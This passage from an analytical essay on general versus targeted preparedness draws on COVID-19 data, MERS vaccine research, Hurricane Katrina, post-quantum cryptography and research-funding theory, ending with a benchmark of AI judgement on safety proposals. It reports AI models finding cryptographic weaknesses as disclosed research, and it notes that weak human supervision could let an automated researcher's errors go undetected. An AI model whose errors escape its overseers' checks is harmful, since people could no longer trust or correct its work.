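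The real figures followed a similar pattern. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, allowing for their income before the pandemic. Each extra 10 per cent on the preparedness index went with 3 per cent more reported deaths, but 7 per cent fewer deaths after correcting for missing ones, and 10 per cent fewer after also allowing for age. The last figure could be anywhere from no difference to nearly 20 per cent fewer. At 100 days, the fully adjusted figure was 16 per cent fewer deaths, so preparation may have helped most at the beginning, when people knew least about the virus.

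*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar explanation by other methods. It attributes much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and the earlier start of the epidemic in highly rated countries. Countries with many international travellers probably had outbreaks sooner, which left them less time to learn from others.

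The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per person was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so they tended to have fewer. Vaccination had begun by then, and countries with well-run health systems may have delivered the doses faster.

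### Trust and the remaining disagreement

Studies that adjusted for differences between countries have had mixed results on whether preparedness helped against COVID-19. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators allowed for age and other differences and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the proportion of infected people who died. They did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. In a 2023 reanalysis in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths to get round under-reporting and adjusted them for age. They found fewer excess deaths in countries with better preparedness scores.

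Age adjustment can't fully explain the two teams' disagreement, since both adjusted for age. They also measured different outcomes. Excess deaths are the deaths beyond what a country would have expected without the pandemic, including those of people who died because hospitals were full. Counting them doesn't require Covid-19 tests, but in countries with poor death records, researchers have to estimate them with statistical models. The correction is therefore often least certain in the countries where it matters most. In July 2026, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still described the differences between countries as incompletely explained.

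The result about trust doesn't count against general preparedness as such, because people who trust their government are more likely to follow its advice in a flood or a cyberattack as well as in a pandemic. But trust is much harder to build than a laboratory. It may also be a sign of something else, such as low corruption, that improves many things at once.

If general work also removed 10 per cent of unlisted risk from AI, it would be better than targeted work in the earlier comparison once a third of all risk was unlisted. But 10 per cent is probably too high for AI, because the index's designers chose measures for infectious disease and the surprise was an infectious disease. Nobody knows what it would cost to gain the equivalent of 10 per cent on such an index for AI.

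### Work on MERS that sped up Covid vaccines

Some of the best preparation for Covid-19 was research on MERS, a rare disease that spreads poorly between people. Hallett gives its worldwide total as 2,519 cases and 866 deaths. A funder who judged the research only by the MERS deaths it could prevent might reasonably have spent the money on malaria instead.

Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter human cells, and the protein changes shape during entry. Antibodies work best if they recognise the earlier shape, but in a vaccine the unstable protein tends to change too early. In 2017 researchers working on MERS showed they could hold the spike in its original shape by replacing two of its building blocks with a stiffer one called proline. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, vaccine designers made the same change at the matching place.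 Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both used it in their vaccines, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks after the genome was published.

Researchers at Oxford had already tested a MERS vaccine in people. They made it by putting the gene for the MERS spike protein into a harmless version of a chimpanzee virus. For Covid-19, they put in the gene for the new coronavirus's spike protein instead.

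This is a success for targeted work, though the work targeted a related threat rather than the one that came. The researchers also drew on work outside coronaviruses. Some of them had previously stabilised a protein from respiratory syncytial virus, which causes chest infections in babies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech also needed messenger RNA, which scientists had developed for many purposes as a way of delivering genetic instructions to cells. Without it, they would have had a good design but a slower way to make the vaccine.

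A funder choosing between these kinds of work can use the earlier rule for targeted bets. Suppose studying one family of viruses would bring a vaccine forward by 12 months if that family caused the next pandemic, while general work on making vaccines would bring one forward by 3 months whatever the cause. Studying the family is the better choice if the family has more than a one in four chance of causing the next pandemic. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on disease surveillance, told the UK inquiry that before 2020 a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet".

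The vaccines also arrived sooner because governments paid for factories before they knew which vaccines worked, and because so many people were catching the virus that large trials finished quickly. We can't say how many months MERS research saved, and we would hear less about it if the pandemic had come from a different family of viruses.

### The search for cancer viruses

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute began what became the Virus Cancer Program. Scientists knew that viruses caused cancer in chickens and mice, and they hoped to find human cancer viruses and make vaccines against them. Judged by that original goal, the program was an expensive disappointment, because it never found a virus behind most common human cancers.

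But many of the animal cancer viruses were retroviruses, which copy their genetic material from RNA into DNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered the enzyme that does this, reverse transcriptase. Researchers looking for human cancer viruses then tested for the enzyme as a sign of a retrovirus, and learned how to grow the blood cells in which such a virus might live.

Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981. In 1983, a French team found reverse transcriptase activity in a patient's cells, which helped it identify the virus now called HIV. American researchers had spent years looking for leukaemia viruses, so they already had trained people and the right tests when they applied their methods to AIDS.

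The transfer depended on the coincidence that HIV is a retrovirus. If a bacterium had caused AIDS, the same tests would have found nothing. The tools also helped more with identifying the virus than with treating or preventing infection. There was no highly effective treatment until the mid-1990s, there is still no vaccine, and HIV has killed more than 40 million people.

The program was ambitious and proved unexpectedly useful against AIDS, but this doesn't support high-variance strategies, because a wide spread of outcomes wasn't what helped. The tests and skills would have been just as useful if they had come from a cautious program with modest aims. People also remember this case because it worked. A fairer estimate would start with all the research funded for one disease and count what it produced for others, for instance in patents.

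### Planning for terrorism before Hurricane Katrina

A targeted bet can also leave people less prepared for everything else. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, and much of its emergency planning shifted towards terrorism. Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005.

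According to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina. He criticised poor communications, agencies that didn't coordinate, and emergency supplies that didn't arrive where people most needed them.

None of those failures is specific to hurricanes. A city recovering from a large terrorist attack would also need working radios, clear orders and deliveries of water. If the department couldn't provide them after Katrina, it probably wasn't well prepared for the terrorist attacks it had chosen to focus on either. The DHS Office of Inspector General's report (2006) accordingly has a section on working towards "all-hazards" preparedness, emergency planners' term for preparation that would help in any disaster.

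Eric Holdeman ran the emergency office in King County, Washington, thousands of kilometres from the hurricane. He told the Los Angeles Times for *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* that before the 2001 attacks his staff had spent 75 per cent of their time preparing for natural hazards, mostly earthquakes. That share had since fallen to 25 per cent, and they spent the rest of their time administering Homeland Security grants. Most of the time taken from natural hazards had therefore gone to paperwork rather than terrorism drills.

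Targeted work can make other dangers worse even when it isn't dangerous in itself. In Holdeman's office, for example, the same few people are responsible for several threats, so a new priority leaves them less time for the others.

*A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the congressional investigation, offered a rival explanation for the failure, which was that the storm might have overwhelmed an organisation that would have coped with a smaller one. It agreed that the federal government was unprepared, but found that FEMA's response was in some respects greater than ever. The Hudson Institute (2006) suggested studying Hurricane Rita, which came less than a month after Katrina and apparently drew a better national response. FEMA still belonged to the same department, so its place there can't explain the difference. Officials may have been more alert after Katrina.

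A hurricane in New Orleans was also plainly a listed danger, since officials had held an exercise in 2004 about an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Katrina therefore shows one listed danger drawing attention away from another. It still suggests that an AI company that assigns all its safety staff to one urgent threat should check whether anyone is still watching the others.

### Cryptography built for quantum computers

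On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed and fixing the code won't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and didn't name the algorithms.

People already had a replacement, designed for a different threat. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography in use by quickly solving the underlying mathematical problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore ran a long public competition for methods that such a computer couldn't break. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and the weaknesses the AI models found don't affect them.

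The defence transferred because NIST replaced the vulnerable mathematics. That helps against anyone who could exploit the weakness, with or without a quantum computer. If governments had instead tried to keep quantum computers out of the wrong hands, that might have worked well against the threat they had named, but it would have done nothing about an AI model running on ordinary chips.

Timing also mattered. NIST took nearly a decade to create these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to the new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is possible only because the standards exist. Everyone else still has much of the work to do. Switching also can't protect secret messages that eavesdroppers have already copied and may be able to read later.

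A defence against quantum computers doesn't always work against AI. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a further NIST standard. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK's designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

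For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. That removed much of its appeal, and the designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

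The attack used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. So they knew about the danger but not how likely it was. Researchers had already broken another candidate, SIKE, more completely, in an hour on a laptop. Neither attack needed a quantum computer.

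NIST's competition provided much of the general preparedness here, because it invited people to attack the candidates by any method they could think of. Suppose a fifth of candidates have a serious hidden flaw, and human reviewers find half of the flaws. A candidate that survives still has about an 11 per cent chance of being flawed. If AI reviewers then find 80 per cent of the remaining flaws, a candidate that survives both reviews has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

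HAWK's failure also did little harm, because nobody had deployed it. In that respect, the competition resembled the high-variance funding that Pace favoured, which also tries many candidates and drops most of them early. But NIST used the competition to reduce risk, since it wanted the public to depend only on the candidates that survived.

The transfer was still between two fairly similar threats, both attacks on the mathematics behind cryptography. Cryptographers had always expected that somebody might find a better attack, though few expected an AI model to do it so soon. Newer models may yet find flaws in the new standards. One precaution is to make an attacker break two schemes that rely on unrelated mathematics. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both do is only 1 per cent. Many internet services already combine an old scheme with a new one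 in this way, but this protects them less if the old scheme is one that AI models have weakened.

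## How to search when the answer is not on the list

NIST could invite many candidate schemes because cryptographers can recognise a broken one. People looking for a danger or a remedy that nobody has thought of may not have that advantage, and they must also decide whether to pursue several lines of research at once or one at a time. By June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, it plans to back a portfolio of neglected research bets because "alignment is not on track". Its founders could instead have put everyone on one line of research and changed course as they learned.

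### Keeping the best of ten

Funding many ideas can work because people can use only the best result. Suppose the quality of research projects follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A funder who backs one project gets 0 on average. If she backs ten independent projects and uses only the best, she gets 1.54 on average. With a standard deviation of 2 she would get 3.08, although the average project would be no better. Wider variation in quality therefore helps a search even when there is no threshold to reach.

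But she has to know which project is best. If a judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the project with the top rating has an expected quality of about 0.46. In general the expected gain is

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $m_n$ is the expected best of $n$ draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

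Adding more projects makes up for poor judgement very slowly. With 100 projects, $m_n$ is 2.51, so the weak judge gains 0.75. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 gains 0.92 from only ten projects, and the weak judge would need nearly 600 to match that.

### Trying designs together or in turn

Economists at the RAND Corporation studied this choice for the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) argues that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when people want a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

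*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) extends an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer added the option of building them in turn and stopping at the first good design.

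| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes cost less than one on average because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Building them one after another is cheapest but slowest, and it stops being the best choice once a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. Scherer adds that there is more reason to work this way if each finished project improves the next one's chances. Running projects at the same time makes more sense if people can use what they learn from one project in the others.

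The two methods can also be combined. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule is to start 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping after a success. She would fund at most 60 projects, and about 23 on average. If she had time for just one round, she would have to fund all 60. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years has time for fewer rounds than someone who expects it in 2040.

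Trying several approaches at once also reduces the risk of committing too early to the wrong one. The United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and Scherer notes that which ones looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

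### Which option to try first

A funder who tries options one at a time still has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a company that can develop two cheaper ways of making a product but will use only one. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing.

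If the company could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for omega. If it can develop both in turn, it should start with omega. If we ignore the delays and interest in Weitzman's version, starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha is worth 75, because the company doesn't have to pay for alpha when omega succeeds.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a "reservation price" $z$, which solves

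$$c=E[\max(x-z,\,0)]$$

where $c$ is the cost of trying the option and $x$ is its uncertain reward. If the company already had something worth $z$, trying the option would be just worth its cost. Here $z$ is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The company should always try the remaining option with the highest $z$, and stop once its best result so far is worth more than every remaining $z$. Only rewards above $z$ enter the formula, so it doesn't matter how disappointing the failures are.

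This is probably the best formal argument for trying long shots early, but it supports them less than it seems to when the search is for one missing idea. If every success is worth the same, Weitzman's rule is to try whatever has the highest chance of success per dollar, so a strange project gets no priority for being a long shot. It would if successes differed enormously in value, as Pace's claim about heavy-tailed impact implies.

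The order can also reverse when time is short. A company that can try only one process should choose alpha, and Weitzman expects a fixed deadline to similarly shift the best search towards less risky options. So a short deadline is a reason to try more options at once, but not necessarily stranger ones.

Failures matter again if they can do lasting damage. Weitzman notes in a footnote that the same mathematics can include a chance that trying an option causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and wipes out all rewards. If developing omega had a 10 per cent chance of such an accident, the company should still begin with it. Above about 13 per cent it should begin with alpha, and at 20 per cent it shouldn't try omega at all. These figures include only the lost rewards, and an AI accident would usually do further harm.

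Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that a similar rule works for many kinds of searcher who learn about the options as they go. Both models start with options that the searcher can already tell apart. Weitzman notes that his model leaves out the random appearance of new opportunities, which is the case that matters most when the right hypothesis is missing.

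### When the plan leaves out something important

Sommer and Loch (2004) address this problem in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*. They use "unforeseeable uncertainty" to mean that people can't recognise which variables matter or how they are related, so they can't plan their actions in advance. "Complexity" means that many variables interact, which makes it hard to work out the best action beforehand.

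One way to search is trial-and-error learning, in which a team changes its actions and even its goals as new information appears. Another is selectionism, in which people pursue several approaches independently and pick the best one afterwards.

Whether to run trials in turn or all at once depends partly on how complex the problem is. Suppose a design involves ten yes-or-no decisions, which allows 1,024 designs. If each decision helps or hurts separately, a team can change one at a time, keep whatever helps, and reach the best design after testing ten changes. Ten designs chosen at random would include the best one only about 1 per cent of the time. But if the decisions interact so strongly that only one combination works and all the others fail equally badly, the team learns almost nothing from each failure. Ten trials in turn are then no better than ten at once, and they take much longer.

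Most research is probably somewhere between these extremes. A team improves its idea step by step until no small change helps, though a very different idea might have been better. If a team starting from a random idea has a one in five chance of reaching the best one, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five teams starting independently will reach it. This would be a reason to fund several teams and let each improve its own idea.

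Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, tested the comparison on 58 new ventures. Ordinary risk planning was enough when uncertainty and complexity were both low. Trial-and-error learning had the highest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When complexity was high too, selectionism was better, but only if the company could wait to choose among its trials until it saw how they performed in the market.

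That is a small sample, with only about five ventures per group if they were spread evenly across high and low uncertainty, high and low complexity, and the three methods. Nobody assigned the methods at random, so well-run companies may have chosen suitable methods but succeeded for other reasons. An earlier version, *Mastering Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, drew on 62 start-ups in Shanghai, which are quite different from alignment researchers.

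The condition about waiting is still convincing, because someone who chooses early can judge only what is visible then. Suppose the visible part of a project's quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden part, which nobody thought to measure, has a standard deviation of 3. A funder who picks the best of ten projects on the visible part gains 1.54 on average. If she waits until she can see both parts, she gains about 4.9.

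Waiting is especially hard in alignment. A start-up can sell two versions of a product and see which one customers buy. But a method for controlling an AI system far more capable than people may not get a real test until somebody relies on it, and by then a wrong choice could be irreversible. Researchers can test methods on weaker systems first, but those tests may miss the factor that nobody has thought of.

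### Freedom to fail in biomedical research

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, chooses scientists rather than projects. It supports them for years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a project described in advance, and is harder to renew if the project fails. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this difference to study how freedom affects research.

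HHMI investigators were outstanding before HHMI chose them, so comparing them with average scientists would be misleading. The researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and then compared how each group's output changed after appointment.

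An HHMI appointment was associated with about 40 per cent more papers overall and nearly twice as many among the most cited 1 per cent. The investigators also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited earlier work. Since their total output rose by a similar proportion, a typical paper was about as likely to flop as before. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that freedom produces more great successes than for the claim that it makes both great successes and flops more likely.

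Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that didn't show in a publication record, and the scientists they picked might have done better anyway. HHMI investigators also got generous funding and a famous affiliation, which can itself attract citations. The comparison can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effect of more money.

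If the effect is real, it doesn't favour either of Sommer and Loch's methods alone, because HHMI backed many scientists at once and let each abandon a plan that wasn't working. HHMI also chose people who had already done excellent research, so the result gives little support to backing eccentrics without a record.

### Money for one disease, patents for another

The NIH also provides unusually good evidence about by-products, which matter more for general preparedness than for high-variance strategies. Most of its institutes cover particular diseases or organs, but the panels that score applications specialise in areas of science and handle work on many diseases. Each institute then funds applications roughly in order of rank until its money runs out.

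*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses these rules to estimate the effect of the funding itself. Applications just above an institute's cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so a research area that happens to have more applications just above the line gets a windfall that has little to do with how promising it is. Comparing areas with larger and smaller windfalls showed that an extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents by private companies. Roughly half of the patents that came from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for.

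This is much better evidence than the story of the cancer viruses, because it also counts the grants that led nowhere. But the windfalls show only the effect of grants near the cut-off. The study counts patents rather than treatments, and it can trace research only if companies built on it and left a record. The other diseases were also all known, so the study measures only transfer between problems already on the list.

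Suppose, as a rough illustration, that targeted AI work had by-products on this scale and removed as much risk from other dangers as from its own target. In the earlier example, targeted work removed 30 per cent of a threat and general work removed 7.5 per cent of all risk, so targeted work was better only if the threat made up more than 25 per cent of the total. With the by-products, the threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent. But biomedical researchers share cells, proteins and laboratory methods, and nobody has shown that defences against different AI dangers have as much in common.

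### Choosing between safety proposals

Medical funders can at least count citations and patents. For alignment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between research proposals as experienced safety researchers do. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for short empirical projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

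The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the researcher's choice 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. It reached 60 only at its highest reasoning effort, and at low effort it scored 48. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human experts would match the researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. *TastyBench* (2025) had earlier found models bad at predicting how quickly papers gain citations, though it cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

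These percentages can be turned into correlations. If quality and ratings both follow bell curves, a judge whose ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality picks the better of two random projects with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77 per cent to about 0.75. A funder would gain about 0.48 standard deviations by letting Fable 5 choose the best of ten, and about 1.15 by asking a human expert.

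Both figures are too generous. They are based on the assumption that the researchers' preferences were correct, and the pairs were easier than most because somebody had seen a clear difference. When all the researchers gave their first impressions, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. If each score reflected true quality plus an independent error, a single researcher's scores would have a correlation of about 0.31 with quality, no better than Fable 5's apparent score. Averaging four researchers' scores would raise the correlation to 0.54 and the gain from ten proposals to 0.83, so extra reviewers look well worth adding.

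A commenter on *TASTE* fairly objected that both sides had too little chance to do well, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web. Misreading explained 17 per cent of the researchers' disagreements, and more time would probably remove many of those. But more time might not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

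The test also provides little evidence about the most unusual ideas. A model wrote all the proposals in a familiar format, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what a researcher already preferred. If the missing hypothesis looks misguided to most experts, a judge who agreed with them perfectly would reject it.

### What weak judgement does to many bets

If funders can't tell good proposals from bad ones but can recognise a good result, they should fund more proposals, because they can't safely leave any out. If they can't recognise a good result either, funding more doesn't help. Suppose one of 20 proposals contains the right idea and a funder picks five at random. She has a 25 per cent chance of funding the right idea, and the same chance of ending up with it if she can identify it once the work is finished. If she has to guess among the five results, her chance of ending up with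 it falls to 5 per cent, the same as if she had funded only one proposal.

Weak judgement also reduces the value of a wide spread in project quality. A funder choosing the best of ten projects might draw them from a group with a standard deviation of 1 or from one with a standard deviation of 2. With perfect judgement, she could accept an average up to 1.54 units lower in the more varied group. If her judgements had a correlation of only 0.3 with the projects' true value, she should accept an average no more than 0.46 units lower. So a funder of strange research needs either good judgement or strange projects that are nearly as good on average as ordinary ones.

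None of this makes a single line of research safer. A team that learns by trial and error also has to judge whether each change was an improvement. Suppose the effects of possible changes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the team keeps every change it rates as positive. After considering ten changes, the team gains about 4 units on average if its judgement is perfect, but only about 1.2 if its ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. Weak judgement reduces the gains from both methods by the same proportion.

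*TASTE* measures judgement of proposals, but finished work is often easier to judge. For example, automated researchers at Anthropic had benchmarks that showed which of their fixes worked. Anthropic contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that on such tasks, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors go undetected. Developing a new explanation of how AI could go wrong is usually closer to these hard-to-supervise tasks. A funder can make the work easier to judge by asking each project, before it gets most of its money, to name an observation that would come out differently if its idea were right.
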